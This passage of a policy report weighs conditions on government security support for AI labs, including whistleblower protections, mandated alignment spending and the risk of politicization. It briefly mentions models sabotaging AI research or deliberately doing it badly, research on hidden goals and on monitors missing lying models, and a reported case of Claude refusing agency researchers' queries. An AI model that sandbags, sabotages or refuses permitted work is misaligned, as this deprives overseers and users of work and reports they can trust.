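- If the Labor Department has not decided a complaint within 180 days, the employee can go to a federal court.

Wilson and colleagues draw the last point from a case in aviation. The Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, and he died during his deposition three years later.

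Equity matters because it makes up much of a lab employee's pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose an engineer loses a year's cash pay of $300,000 and $2 million in equity. Double back pay that counted only cash would return $600,000 of her $2.3 million loss. Courts might award more, but the case law is unsettled, and she would have to decide whether to speak before knowing how much she could recover.

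The guides disagree about going to the press. Gitau and colleagues would protect it as a last resort, when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch, who both also worked on the Gitau paper, advise against it in a guide published the same month because American law has no precedent for it. The dispute matters little for a secure site, since Gitau and colleagues exclude classified information.

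For a lab in California, some of these terms repeat existing law. The new terms are the protection for outside evaluators, the treatment of equity and visas, and the classified channel. None of these delays a model, so a lab would find them much easier to accept than a pause in training.

A whistleblower clause in the government's agreement with a lab would not by itself give employees a right they could enforce. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let health clinics sue drug manufacturers over a pricing agreement between the manufacturers and the government, even though the agreement was meant to help the clinics. Officials should therefore require the lab to write the protections into every employment contract, so that employees can sue to enforce them.

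## Requiring spending on alignment research

Whistleblower protection can help officials learn that a lab skipped a test it had promised to run, but it doesn't make the lab do research it never promised. A government could therefore also require a lab that accepts security support to pay for alignment research.

Of the three disputed duties, this one has the least to do with security. Its supporters argue that labs spend too little on preventing accidents because they bear only part of the harm. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) argues that companies will fix the failures their customers notice, such as a chatbot that gives bad service, but have much less reason to pay for basic research into why models develop unexpected abilities, because it earns little in the short run.

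### Five forms of the duty

| Form | What the lab does | What officials check | How a lab could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research budget | Spends, say, 10% on alignment | Accounts | Calls other work alignment |
| Share of computing power | Reserves part of its chips | Usage logs | Assigns its oldest chips |
| Matched funding | Adds a dollar for each public dollar | Invoices for listed projects | Lists projects it had already planned |
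| Payment into a shared fund | Sends money to a fund that outsiders run | Bank records | Cuts its own alignment work |
| Access for outside researchers | Lends models, chips and engineers | Researchers' accounts of what they got | Offers outdated models |

Britain has a similar shared fund. In July 2025 its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million for outside researchers. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are among the partners, but they joined voluntarily.

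The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, gives the most detailed plan for a minimum share in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). Under the plan, the government would require labs to use a set share of their computing power for safety research that they publish, or to donate that share to outside safety nonprofits. The share would start at about 5% and could later rise to 25%. The plan would bind every American frontier lab by regulation and does not involve security support.

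### One third, and 20%

The best-known figure comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This category is broader than alignment and would also include work on biased hiring software. The figure reflects a priority rather than an estimate of how much research the problem needs.

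In July 2023 OpenAI made the most prominent promise by a lab to spend on alignment research. It announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date", spread over four years. It disbanded the team ten months later, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the team never received anything close to that share. About six anonymous sources told him that managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports their account. According to Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

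The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. OpenAI later told US senators that it had committed the computing power to AI safety in general over several years, so by its own account it did not break the promise by failing to supply one team.

The words "secured to date" also mattered because a lab's computing power grows quickly, and a fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023 would soon be a small part of its total. Anthropic's spending on computing rose fourfold in the year to mid-2026. If OpenAI's stock of chips had grown at that rate, 20% of the original stock would have equalled 5% of the total after one year and 1.25% after two. A support agreement would need to specify which year's total the percentage applies to, how much the lab owes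 each quarter, and how many older chips count as one new one.

### How $600 million becomes $100 million

Suppose a lab has a research budget of $10 billion and spends 4% of it, or $400 million, on alignment. Its support agreement requires 10%, so it must spend another $600 million. The lab already spends $500 million on product safety, such as filters that block harmful requests, and the agreement does not specify whether that counts. The lab reclassifies this work as alignment and adds $100 million of new research. Its reported alignment spending rises by 150%, but its actual alignment spending rises by only 25%.

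The lab can also shrink the budget that the percentage applies to. If it moves $2 billion of training runs into its product budget, it owes only 10% of $8 billion, or $800 million. The original $400 million and the relabelled $500 million together exceed that, so the lab doesn't need to spend any more on alignment.

China has run a policy much like this one. Companies whose research spending passed a set share of their sales paid corporate tax at 15% instead of 25%. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) used tax records to show that reported research jumped at the threshold while other administrative expenses dropped, which suggests that companies had relabelled some of those expenses as research. The paper estimates that relabelling accounted for about 24% of reported research. At that rate, $242 million of the lab's reported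 $1 billion would be relabelled and $358 million would be new. That is much better than in the invented example, but "alignment" is vaguer than "research", so a lab would have more room to relabel other spending.

Officials could define alignment research narrowly and have an auditor apply the definition to the year before the agreement as well as the years after. They could then require labs to increase spending over that baseline year instead of meeting a fixed percentage. American law has a similar rule for federal money to schools in poor areas, which must add to state and local funding and not replace it. One drawback is that a lab already spending 12% would have to spend more, while a rival could comply by going from 2% to 4%. A lab that expected the rule would also have a reason to delay new alignment projects until the baseline year was over.

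The AI Futures Project's plan avoids having to define safety research. The group thinks a regulator would struggle to separate safety research from capability research, because most projects will mix the two and the lab knows far more about them. Auditors would instead mainly check that the lab had published its code and results. A lab that counted capability research toward its safety spending would therefore be paying for work that its competitors could use.

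Publication fits badly with a security programme, however. The same plan lets labs withhold code that would reveal a model's architecture, and says that too much openness might lead them to keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments. A lab at a site built to stop foreign spies would ask for many more exceptions. Officials could let auditors with security clearance read the withheld material, but the auditors would then have to make the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

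### Whether to start high or low

The plan starts at 5% because its writers want a share low enough to do little harm if the lab spends it all on capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to start high. Its economic model divides a lab's computing power among capability research, safety research and customers during 18 months of very fast progress. At the start, safety gets 5% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project's own worked example.

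Gan compares two rules with the same total loss to customers. A constant safety share of 14.8% lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 58%. A share of 25.8% for the first 30% of capability gains, then returning to 5%, lowers it to about 52%. The second rule does better because safety knowledge gained early protects against every later, more dangerous model, and because a high safety share hurts customers least while models are still weak.

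Gan describes these numbers as a conditional scenario, not as estimates of real probabilities, and assumes a value for the productivity of safety research. The model also assumes that a regulator can see what share of computing power goes to safety. If officials can see this, requiring a high share at first and lowering it later probably does more for safety than starting low, but if they can't, they have good reason to start low.

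### What labs say they spend

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier lab that has published a figure for how much of its computing power goes to safety. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers a sample week, 13 to 20 July. About 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development that week went to safety, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. For AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* adds that the figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally.

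The figure covers only one week, and Anthropic did the counting itself. It plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, which would make later figures more reliable.

Anthropic has not said how many dollars it spends on safety research. Its draft prospectus for selling shares to the public does not include the figure, according to *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* in The Indian Express. In the prospectus, the company says the returns on this spending are unclear and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff.

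Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports a computing bill of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026 and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went on training, research and internal use. If the July share held for the whole half-year, safety research used roughly $360 million of computing. A 10% minimum would have required about $240 million more, a 20% minimum about $830 million more, and a one-third minimum about $1.6 billion more. These estimates exclude salaries.

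The result also depends on which computing total the share is measured against. Research and internal use made up about 66% of Anthropic's computing bill, so 6% of research computing is only about 4% of all its computing. In the same week, the lab could truthfully report 4%, 6% or, for its AI-driven research, 12%. With the minimum set at 10%, it would pass only on the last measure.

The lab would also have to take the extra computing power from other uses. Anthropic earned $16.29 billion from $2.38 billion of computing for customers, or nearly $7 of revenue per dollar. If it took the $240 million of computing needed for a 10% minimum from customers, it could lose about $1.6 billion in sales, assuming that computing would have earned the average. It would presumably take the computing from capability research instead. Gan finds that slowing capability research is also the cheaper way for society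 to pay for safety when at least 73% of a lab's computing spending goes to something other than paying customers, as Anthropic's accounts show.

### Public research money and private spending

Attaching a condition to a subsidy raises the older economic question of whether public money for research adds to what companies spend or replaces it.

Bronzini and Iachini (2014), in *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?*, studied a programme in northern Italy that scored companies' research proposals and funded those above a cutoff. Companies just above and just below the cutoff were similar, so any difference in their later investment was probably due to the grant. They found no significant increase in investment overall. Small firms raised their investment by about as much as they received, while larger firms did not raise theirs.

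Research on defence funding suggests the opposite. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) studied industries across rich countries and firms in France. It used changes in military research budgets, which governments mostly make for reasons unrelated to what companies would have spent anyway. A 10% rise in government-funded research led to a rise of about 4% in companies' own research spending.

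The Italian study has the cleaner comparison, and its result for larger firms is more relevant because a frontier lab can raise the money for any project it wants. The defence result covers whole industries, including firms that took up a technology after the state had paid for its early stages. Neither study examined a requirement to spend on one kind of research, and the largest Italian firms were far smaller than OpenAI. Still, a cash grant with no audited baseline would probably do little to change a rich lab's alignment spending.

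Some of the money would also go into higher pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that increases in American government research funding raised scientists' wages, since the number of scientists can't grow quickly. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. Experienced alignment researchers are scarcer than engineers were then, so suddenly requiring several labs to spend more could lead them to hire one another's staff.

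### Alignment research that sells products

Customers want models that follow instructions and don't invent facts, so some alignment research pays for itself. The most famous case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed it partly for safety, and it later helped make ChatGPT a success. Under the heading "Safety leads to sales", Fortune links Anthropic's research on alignment and on the inner workings of its models to the concerns of its business customers.

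Research that serves both safety and products can make models safer, but a lab would do it even if public support didn't require it. It also makes safety spending harder to measure. Suppose a lab uses 6% of its research computing purely for safety and 8% for projects that serve safety and products equally. Under Anthropic's cautious rule, which excludes those mixed projects, the lab reports 6%. If it counts all of them, it reports 14% and meets a 10% minimum without changing its research.

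Officials could direct the spending requirement towards research that customers would not pay for, such as training a model to have a hidden goal and checking whether the lab's tests find it, or measuring how often monitoring misses a model that lies. A lab gains little from this work beyond knowing its own weaknesses, so more of the spending would be money it would not otherwise have spent. The lab would also want more in return.

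### AI systems that do alignment research

AI agents have made headcount a poor measure of a lab's commitment to alignment, though it was once a usable one. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people when the company broke it up.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine copies of its model Claude an open-ended problem in AI safety research and let them propose ideas, run experiments and share results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the copies closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. At the self-reported median pay of Anthropic's engineers, about $557,000 a year, that week of work would cost about $22,000. The copies closed about four times as much of the gap for slightly less money.

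Anthropic chose and published this demonstration itself, and the task had a score that the agents could check their ideas against. Many alignment questions, such as whether a model that behaves well is hiding something, have no such score. But agents already do much of the ordinary work. Anthropic had about 30,000 of them working on research and engineering at any one time in August. A lab with ten alignment researchers directing thousands of agents might do more than one with a hundred researchers and few chips.

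This is a reason for officials to measure the duty in computing power. It also eases the shortage of scientists that worried Goolsbee, because a lab can run more agents much faster than it can train scientists. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how research spending is split between equipment and people, and whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Officials could use these figures to adjust the minimum share for alignment research each year.

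A lab could meet its quota for computing power by running agents all night on experiments that nobody reads. A misaligned model might also do the research badly on purpose. The AI Futures Project cites the danger of models sabotaging AI research as one reason to limit which models labs may use for it. An agreement that counts agents' work toward the quota should therefore require people outside the project to reproduce a sample of the results.

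### Paying independent researchers instead

The government could leave the labs' budgets alone and fund alignment research itself. Kraprayoon proposes a consortium under DARPA and the National Science Foundation in which the government pays for researchers and companies contribute access to their models, computing credits and engineers. Companies would keep the commercial rights to the results. A separate fellowship would cost about $40 million a year. On the rough estimate above, Anthropic alone uses about $700 million worth of computing power a year on safety, so direct funding would have to be much larger to rival what labs can do.

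Whether a spending requirement or direct grants would buy more research depends on how well officials know the lab's finances. In the relabelling example, the requirement appears to cost the lab $600 million but actually costs it $100 million. If officials raise their support by $600 million to cover the requirement, they pay $6 for each dollar of new research. Direct grants would do better unless more than five-sixths of the grant money replaced funding that the researchers would have had anyway. If officials know the true cost and pay $100 million, each public dollar buys a dollar of new research, which grants can at best equal.

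A payment into a shared fund avoids much of this uncertainty. If the same lab sent $100 million to an independent fund, officials could confirm the payment from a bank record. The lab might then cut its own $400 million, so the agreement would still need an audited baseline, but a cut to existing projects is easier to spot than a renamed budget line.

Grants are better for work that needs no secret material, such as theory, experiments on models whose weights are public, and research whose conclusions a lab might not like. Small organisations also seem to make good use of grants. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared start-ups that narrowly won or lost research grants from the US Department of Energy and found that an early award roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital.

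Spending conditions are better suited to work that only a lab can do. An outside researcher can't study how deception develops during the training of an unreleased model unless the lab shares that model's training history, and few universities could afford the computing power. Conditions also remain available if Congress refuses to fund grants. Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, propose a danger threshold. Labs would pay nothing until their AI-driven research crossed it, but waiting until then would give up the early start that Gan's model favours.

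The government could also combine the two by paying independent researchers from a public fund and requiring supported labs to give those researchers access to their models. Access is hard to fake, because the researchers would notice if a model was two years old, and it costs a lab much less than a tenth of its research budget. The researchers would need vetting, and some would have to work on the lab's premises, since each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. The fund should choose the researchers, because a lab could drop one who found something embarrassing if it made the choice itself.

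## Whether conditions would politicize safety or security

A fund for independent alignment researchers needs managers, and somebody has to appoint them. Somebody also has to appoint the people who decide whether a lab has followed its safety framework. In the United States most of these choices would fall to the president's administration, and critics fear that politics would follow. They have at least three different fears:

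- Officials might use the conditions for ideological ends that have nothing to do with protecting models or making them safe.
- A new administration that disliked the conditions might end the protection along with them.
- AI safety might come to look like one party's cause, so that the other party opposed it everywhere, including in ordinary legislation.

Any of these could happen without the others. For example, both parties might keep a programme going for decades while each added the terms it preferred.

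### Federal land for data centres

Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, is the closest American precedent for offering labs help in return for safety terms. The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the Pentagon and the Department of Energy each to look for at least three sites on their land that companies could lease for frontier data centres. The data centres were to be running by the end of 2027. Companies would own what they built and pay all the costs, including the market value of the land, so the help consisted of good sites and easier permitting.

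Section 4 of the order lists ten terms for the leases, along with criteria for choosing the tenants. These are the main ones:

| Clause | What the company would have to do | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| (h)(iv) | Follow government standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which cover model weights | Security |
| (h)(v) | Agree to joint research and evaluations with the AI Safety Institute on models at the site | Safety and security |
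| (h)(vi) | Report its investors, and limit the role of any whom officials reject on security grounds | Security |
| (h)(vii) | Help officials assess its models regularly, and offer the government access at market rates or better | Military and intelligence use |
| (h)(ii) | Buy enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour | Climate |
| (h)(viii) | Plan to offer spare computing power to start-ups and small firms | Competition |
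| (g)(viii) | Show plans for prevailing wages, apprenticeships and other high labour standards | Labour |

Clause (h)(v) was the closest to a safety condition. It called for evaluations of "the national-security or other significant risks" of the models, a phrase broad enough to include an agent that escapes its controls. The clause included no requirements for what a lab had to do if a test went badly. None of the ten terms required a safety framework, whistleblower protection or spending on alignment.

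President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025. According to the National Law Review's *From Data Centers to Ideology* (2025), the White House complained in a fact sheet that the order would have burdened data centres with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements". The climate complaint is fair, because the clean-power duty was demanding. A DEI requirement is harder to find in section 4. The closest is the labour criterion, which refers to an earlier Biden order on job standards.

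The stated reasons therefore concern the companion terms, and the security and evaluation terms fell because Trump revoked the whole order at once. But officials fill a fact sheet with the reasons they think will be well received. Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day in office, and in June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that "censorship and regulations" had come in under the guise of national security. On the other hand, Trump left Order 14141 in place for six months, and his administration has since built its own programme for testing models. The safety terms would probably have had a better chance without the clean-power duty, though a single case is not enough to be sure.

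Trump's replacement order still directs agencies to open federal sites to data centres, and it adds possible loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. A project can qualify if its sponsor commits $500 million or if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power. None of the criteria listed by the National Law Review concerns testing models or guarding weights, except for a general one about protecting national security, so companies could now get more help while making fewer commitments.

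This suggests that unpopular conditions need not destroy the support they come with. The conditions themselves may not last, though, since these ended after 190 days.

Support also sometimes collapses. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), and the White House defended the decision by listing small grants for diversity projects. Critics of a security programme could similarly use one silly-sounding alignment grant to attack it. However, foreign aid had few powerful supporters in Washington, whereas both parties want to keep China from getting American models.

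### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Officials can also use their bargaining power to demand fewer safeguards. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could neither enforce these limits technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model. Judge Rita Lin gives this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

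In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from Pentagon business, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the model without restrictions. Lin later said these threats were inconsistent, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

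Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March he made the designation under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

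The two courts disagreed. On 27 August Lin ruled that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government, denied it due process, and misused the procurement statute. The government justified its three actions with only a four-page memorandum, written after two of them. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other statute. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority didn't dispute that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that this statute doesn't require one. It also held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation. Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to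 answer researchers at one agency. Lin had discussed what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their Pentagon work, but it doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). By 20 November the court had not announced a decision. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings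 that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government could also appeal against Lin's ruling, and Axios expected it to (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

Thayer (2026) makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a vendor the military depends on keeps control over lawful military uses. A general would not want to discover a model's limits during a battle. That is a reason to buy from another vendor, which Lin agreed the Pentagon may do, but it doesn't explain a ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

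None of this concerned security support, but a lab whose most valuable models sat behind government guards would have had much more to lose in February than Anthropic did. Officials could require "all lawful uses" in a lease for a secure site as easily as in a purchase contract. If a support agreement had already obliged Anthropic to keep its published limits on use, the Pentagon would have been demanding that the company break a federal agreement. That might have strengthened Anthropic's position, but another administration could as easily have written an agreement requiring the company to drop those limits.

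### Alignment with what?

On the day he revoked Biden's data-centre order, Trump signed another called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows agencies to buy only language models that comply with two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model must put accuracy first and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means it must not favour what the White House calls dogmas, such as DEI, and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into it. New contracts must require the vendor to pay for removing its model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke these principles and failed to fix the violation.

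This is an alignment condition in form, since it sets out how a model should behave and attaches a financial penalty. Most alignment researchers would be happy with the first principle. The second depends on who decides what counts as ideological. According to the National Law Review, Democratic members of the Congressional AI Caucus argued that a fixation on "anti-woke inputs" is itself not neutral.

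The "woke AI" order covers only models that the government buys, and a buyer has wide freedom to specify what it wants. But a support agreement that requires a lab to spend 10% of its research computing on alignment must define the term, and officials could take the definition from that order. The lab could then meet its quota by training models to avoid answers that the administration dislikes. A Democratic administration could instead count work on fairness in hiring software. Either definition would leave less computing for research on whether a model conceals its goals.

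Conditions written in technical terms are harder to politicize. A requirement to "measure how often monitoring misses a model that lies" is difficult to read as partisan. Narrow tests like this would also make a spending duty hard to fake.

### Who the testers answer to

The government body that would probably judge a lab's compliance, now called CAISSI, has had three names in about three years. Lutnick removed "safety" from the name in 2025, and the current name includes "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

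The change in who directs the centre matters more than the names. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed. The three senior CAISSI officials whose move to the White House became news in October will report to these two. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

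The evidence that the centre's staff were asked to report informally to a White House office comes from two former officials, cited anonymously in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* on 8 November. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Some critics fear the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, which it needs.

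Nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result. But the centre has stopped publishing its reports, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if the White House had. The centre's new overseers also have disputes with the labs. Trump has put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, on his new Super Intelligence Force. Michael negotiated with Anthropic last winter and wrote the memorandum that justified blacklisting it. He may be fair about the company's models, but it would be odd to ask Anthropic to let the protection of its weights depend on his fairness.

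Test results are less likely to be politicized if they only determine what a lab must fix. If a lab could lose its clearances over a bad result, both the lab and its rivals would have an incentive to lobby whoever supervises the testers. This is another reason to favor penalties that leave a lab's security support in place.

### Immigration terms on security grants

The US government has already attached political terms to money for physical security. In April 2025 the Department of Homeland Security rewrote the standard terms for its grants, which pay for disaster relief, counter-terrorism and the protection of vulnerable buildings. The new terms required recipients to cooperate with federal immigration enforcement and to make the certification about diversity programmes that Trump had ordered in January. They also included a clause against boycotts of Israeli companies, which the department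 withdrew in August after press reports.

These terms applied to the Nonprofit Security Grant Program, which helps synagogues, mosques, churches and other non-profit organisations pay for guards, cameras and stronger doors. Some Jewish groups objected that a congregation should not have to help with immigration enforcement in order to protect its members from gunmen. Congregations had to choose between accepting the terms and finding the money elsewhere.

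About twenty states sued over the immigration terms. On 24 September 2025 William Smith, a federal judge in Rhode Island, ruled for them in *Illinois v. FEMA*. He found that the department had imposed the terms without a reasoned explanation. He also found that the terms exceeded the government's power to set conditions on federal money because they were vague, coercive and largely unrelated to the purposes of the grants. The department still put the terms in award letters, to take effect if it won on appeal, and in October Smith ordered it to remove them.

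The ruling protected the states that had sued. Security grants reach a synagogue through its state government, so whether a congregation was protected could depend on its state. Contractors have had less relief. In November 2026, Fritzinger, Leonard and Prosen wrote in *Contractor FCA Risk After DEI Order Survives Court Challenge* that the administration's use of federal contracts to enforce employment policies had avoided further judicial scrutiny for the moment.

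The officials who wrote the immigration terms and the people who want alignment terms on security support both rely on protection being very hard to turn down. A rich lab can refuse more easily than a small synagogue can, but the lab may have no other source of classified warnings, while a congregation can at least try to raise money elsewhere. Judge Smith's requirement that a term be related to the purpose of the grant would strike down the immigration terms but not a duty to contain AI agents. The overlap test for safety duties works in roughly the same way.

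### What the Constitution allows the government to ask

The main limit on conditions that affect speech comes from *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). In 2003 Congress offered billions of dollars to organisations that fight HIV abroad, but they could not spend the money on promoting prostitution, and most had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. Several groups that worked with sex workers objected to adopting the policy because it would make their patients distrust them.

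The Supreme Court struck down the policy requirement, 6–2. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government may set conditions that define the programme it is funding, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside that programme. The ban on spending the grant on advocacy only defined the programme, and the groups did not challenge it. The required policy also affected what groups said outside the programme, because a group can't profess a belief when spending the government's money and then disown it the rest of the time. Roberts admitted that the line between the two kinds of condition is not always clear. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought the government was entitled to choose partners who shared its aims.

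An earlier case supports conditions on conduct. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court upheld a law that withheld federal money from universities unless they gave military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court said the law regulated what universities did and left them free to criticise the military.

Most of what a safety framework requires is conduct, such as testing a model before staff use it, so a duty to follow one would probably be constitutional even if it covered models outside the protected site. Publishing the framework is speech, but courts usually uphold rules that make a company disclose facts about its own practices. Drafters should take care with the word "policy", because the HIV groups were required to adopt a policy. A clause can safely require a lab to run certain tests, but one that requires it to declare that AI could wipe out humanity, or that such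 fears are overblown, is very likely unconstitutional.

Whistleblower terms raise the fewest difficulties because they bar the lab from punishing people and don't require it to say anything. A clause that made a lab keep quiet about the government in exchange for security support would raise constitutional problems. Lin's ruling suggests how a court might treat such a clause.

The legal risk of requiring alignment spending depends largely on whose money is spent. When the government pays for research, it can choose the subject. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let it fund family-planning advice that left out abortion. Requiring a lab to spend its own money on alignment reaches beyond the government-funded programme, but still mostly regulates conduct rather than speech. A condition that a supported lab's public chatbot give "ideologically neutral" answers to all users would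 be much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. The outcome would depend partly on whether a model's output counts as its developer's speech, which courts have not settled.

The 2013 case covers only speech, so it would not stop officials from demanding particular conduct for partisan reasons. The states defeated the immigration terms partly by using a coercion doctrine that protects states. A company would therefore have to rely mainly on administrative law, which requires officials to give adequate reasons.

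### Help without conditions is political too

Even if a programme had no safety conditions, the same officials would decide which labs get help. NSPM-11 tells agencies to form security partnerships with "willing" companies but does not say how to choose among them when agencies cannot help them all. An administration could therefore put a friendly lab first and a critical one last without writing any conditions. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic without needing a safety condition to do so.

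Published conditions could make favouritism harder. If any lab that passes a given attack test and completes a list of safety tests is entitled to help, an official who turns a lab away has to explain which requirement it did not meet. Without such rules, there is no standard to judge the decision against.

This reply works better against the claim that security-only support is neutral than against the claim that it is more neutral than support with safety conditions. Security terms give officials fewer subjects to meddle in, and a dispute over whether a door was locked is easier to settle than one over whether a model is biased. Security conditions can still be abused. Clause (h)(vi) of Biden's order would have let two cabinet secretaries limit any investor's role on national security grounds.

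In the earlier example, a safety condition added 2 units of public value to help worth 10. As a rough calculation, suppose there is a chance *d* that later officials replace it with a term that does the public 6 units of harm. The condition is then worth *2(1 − d) − 6d* on average, which is positive only if *d* is below one in four. But officials could do some of that harm anyway, through purchasing, export controls or a supply-chain label. If they could do two-thirds of it without any support agreement, the condition adds only 2 units of harm, and it is worth having whenever *d* is below one half.

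Whether the conditions would politicize safety or security depends mainly on how much extra power they give to officials who want to misuse them. In 2026 they seem to add little power over the big American labs, because the government has already shown that it has many other ways to pressure them. A smaller developer that sold nothing to the government would be more exposed, since the support agreement might give officials their first leverage over it.

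### Whether AI safety is becoming a party cause

In a February post, Trump described a dispute about surveillance and weapons as an attack by the "radical left". *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a Trump-aligned think tank urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier AI poses to the world. If a company's warnings become evidence against it in court, other companies may warn less. Anthropic argued in its petition that the panel's decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026).

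The sides do not follow party lines, though. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director who served in Democratic administrations, backed Anthropic along with other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). A Republican president, George H. W. Bush, appointed the judge who dissented in Anthropic's favour. Republicans and Democrats both sponsor the main federal bill on AI whistleblowers, and Trump persuaded six companies to sign September's White House accord on safety.

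So far one company has become a partisan symbol, but AI safety itself mostly hasn't. Conditions on security support could make safety more partisan or less. They would give opponents something concrete to attack, as the clean-power clause did. But they would be contract clauses that few voters would read, so they would draw less public attention than a fight over a bill called the AI Safety Act. No study appears to have tested whether conditions like these make an issue more partisan, and the cases above are too few and too influenced by Trump's personal quarrels to answer the question.

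### Safeguards

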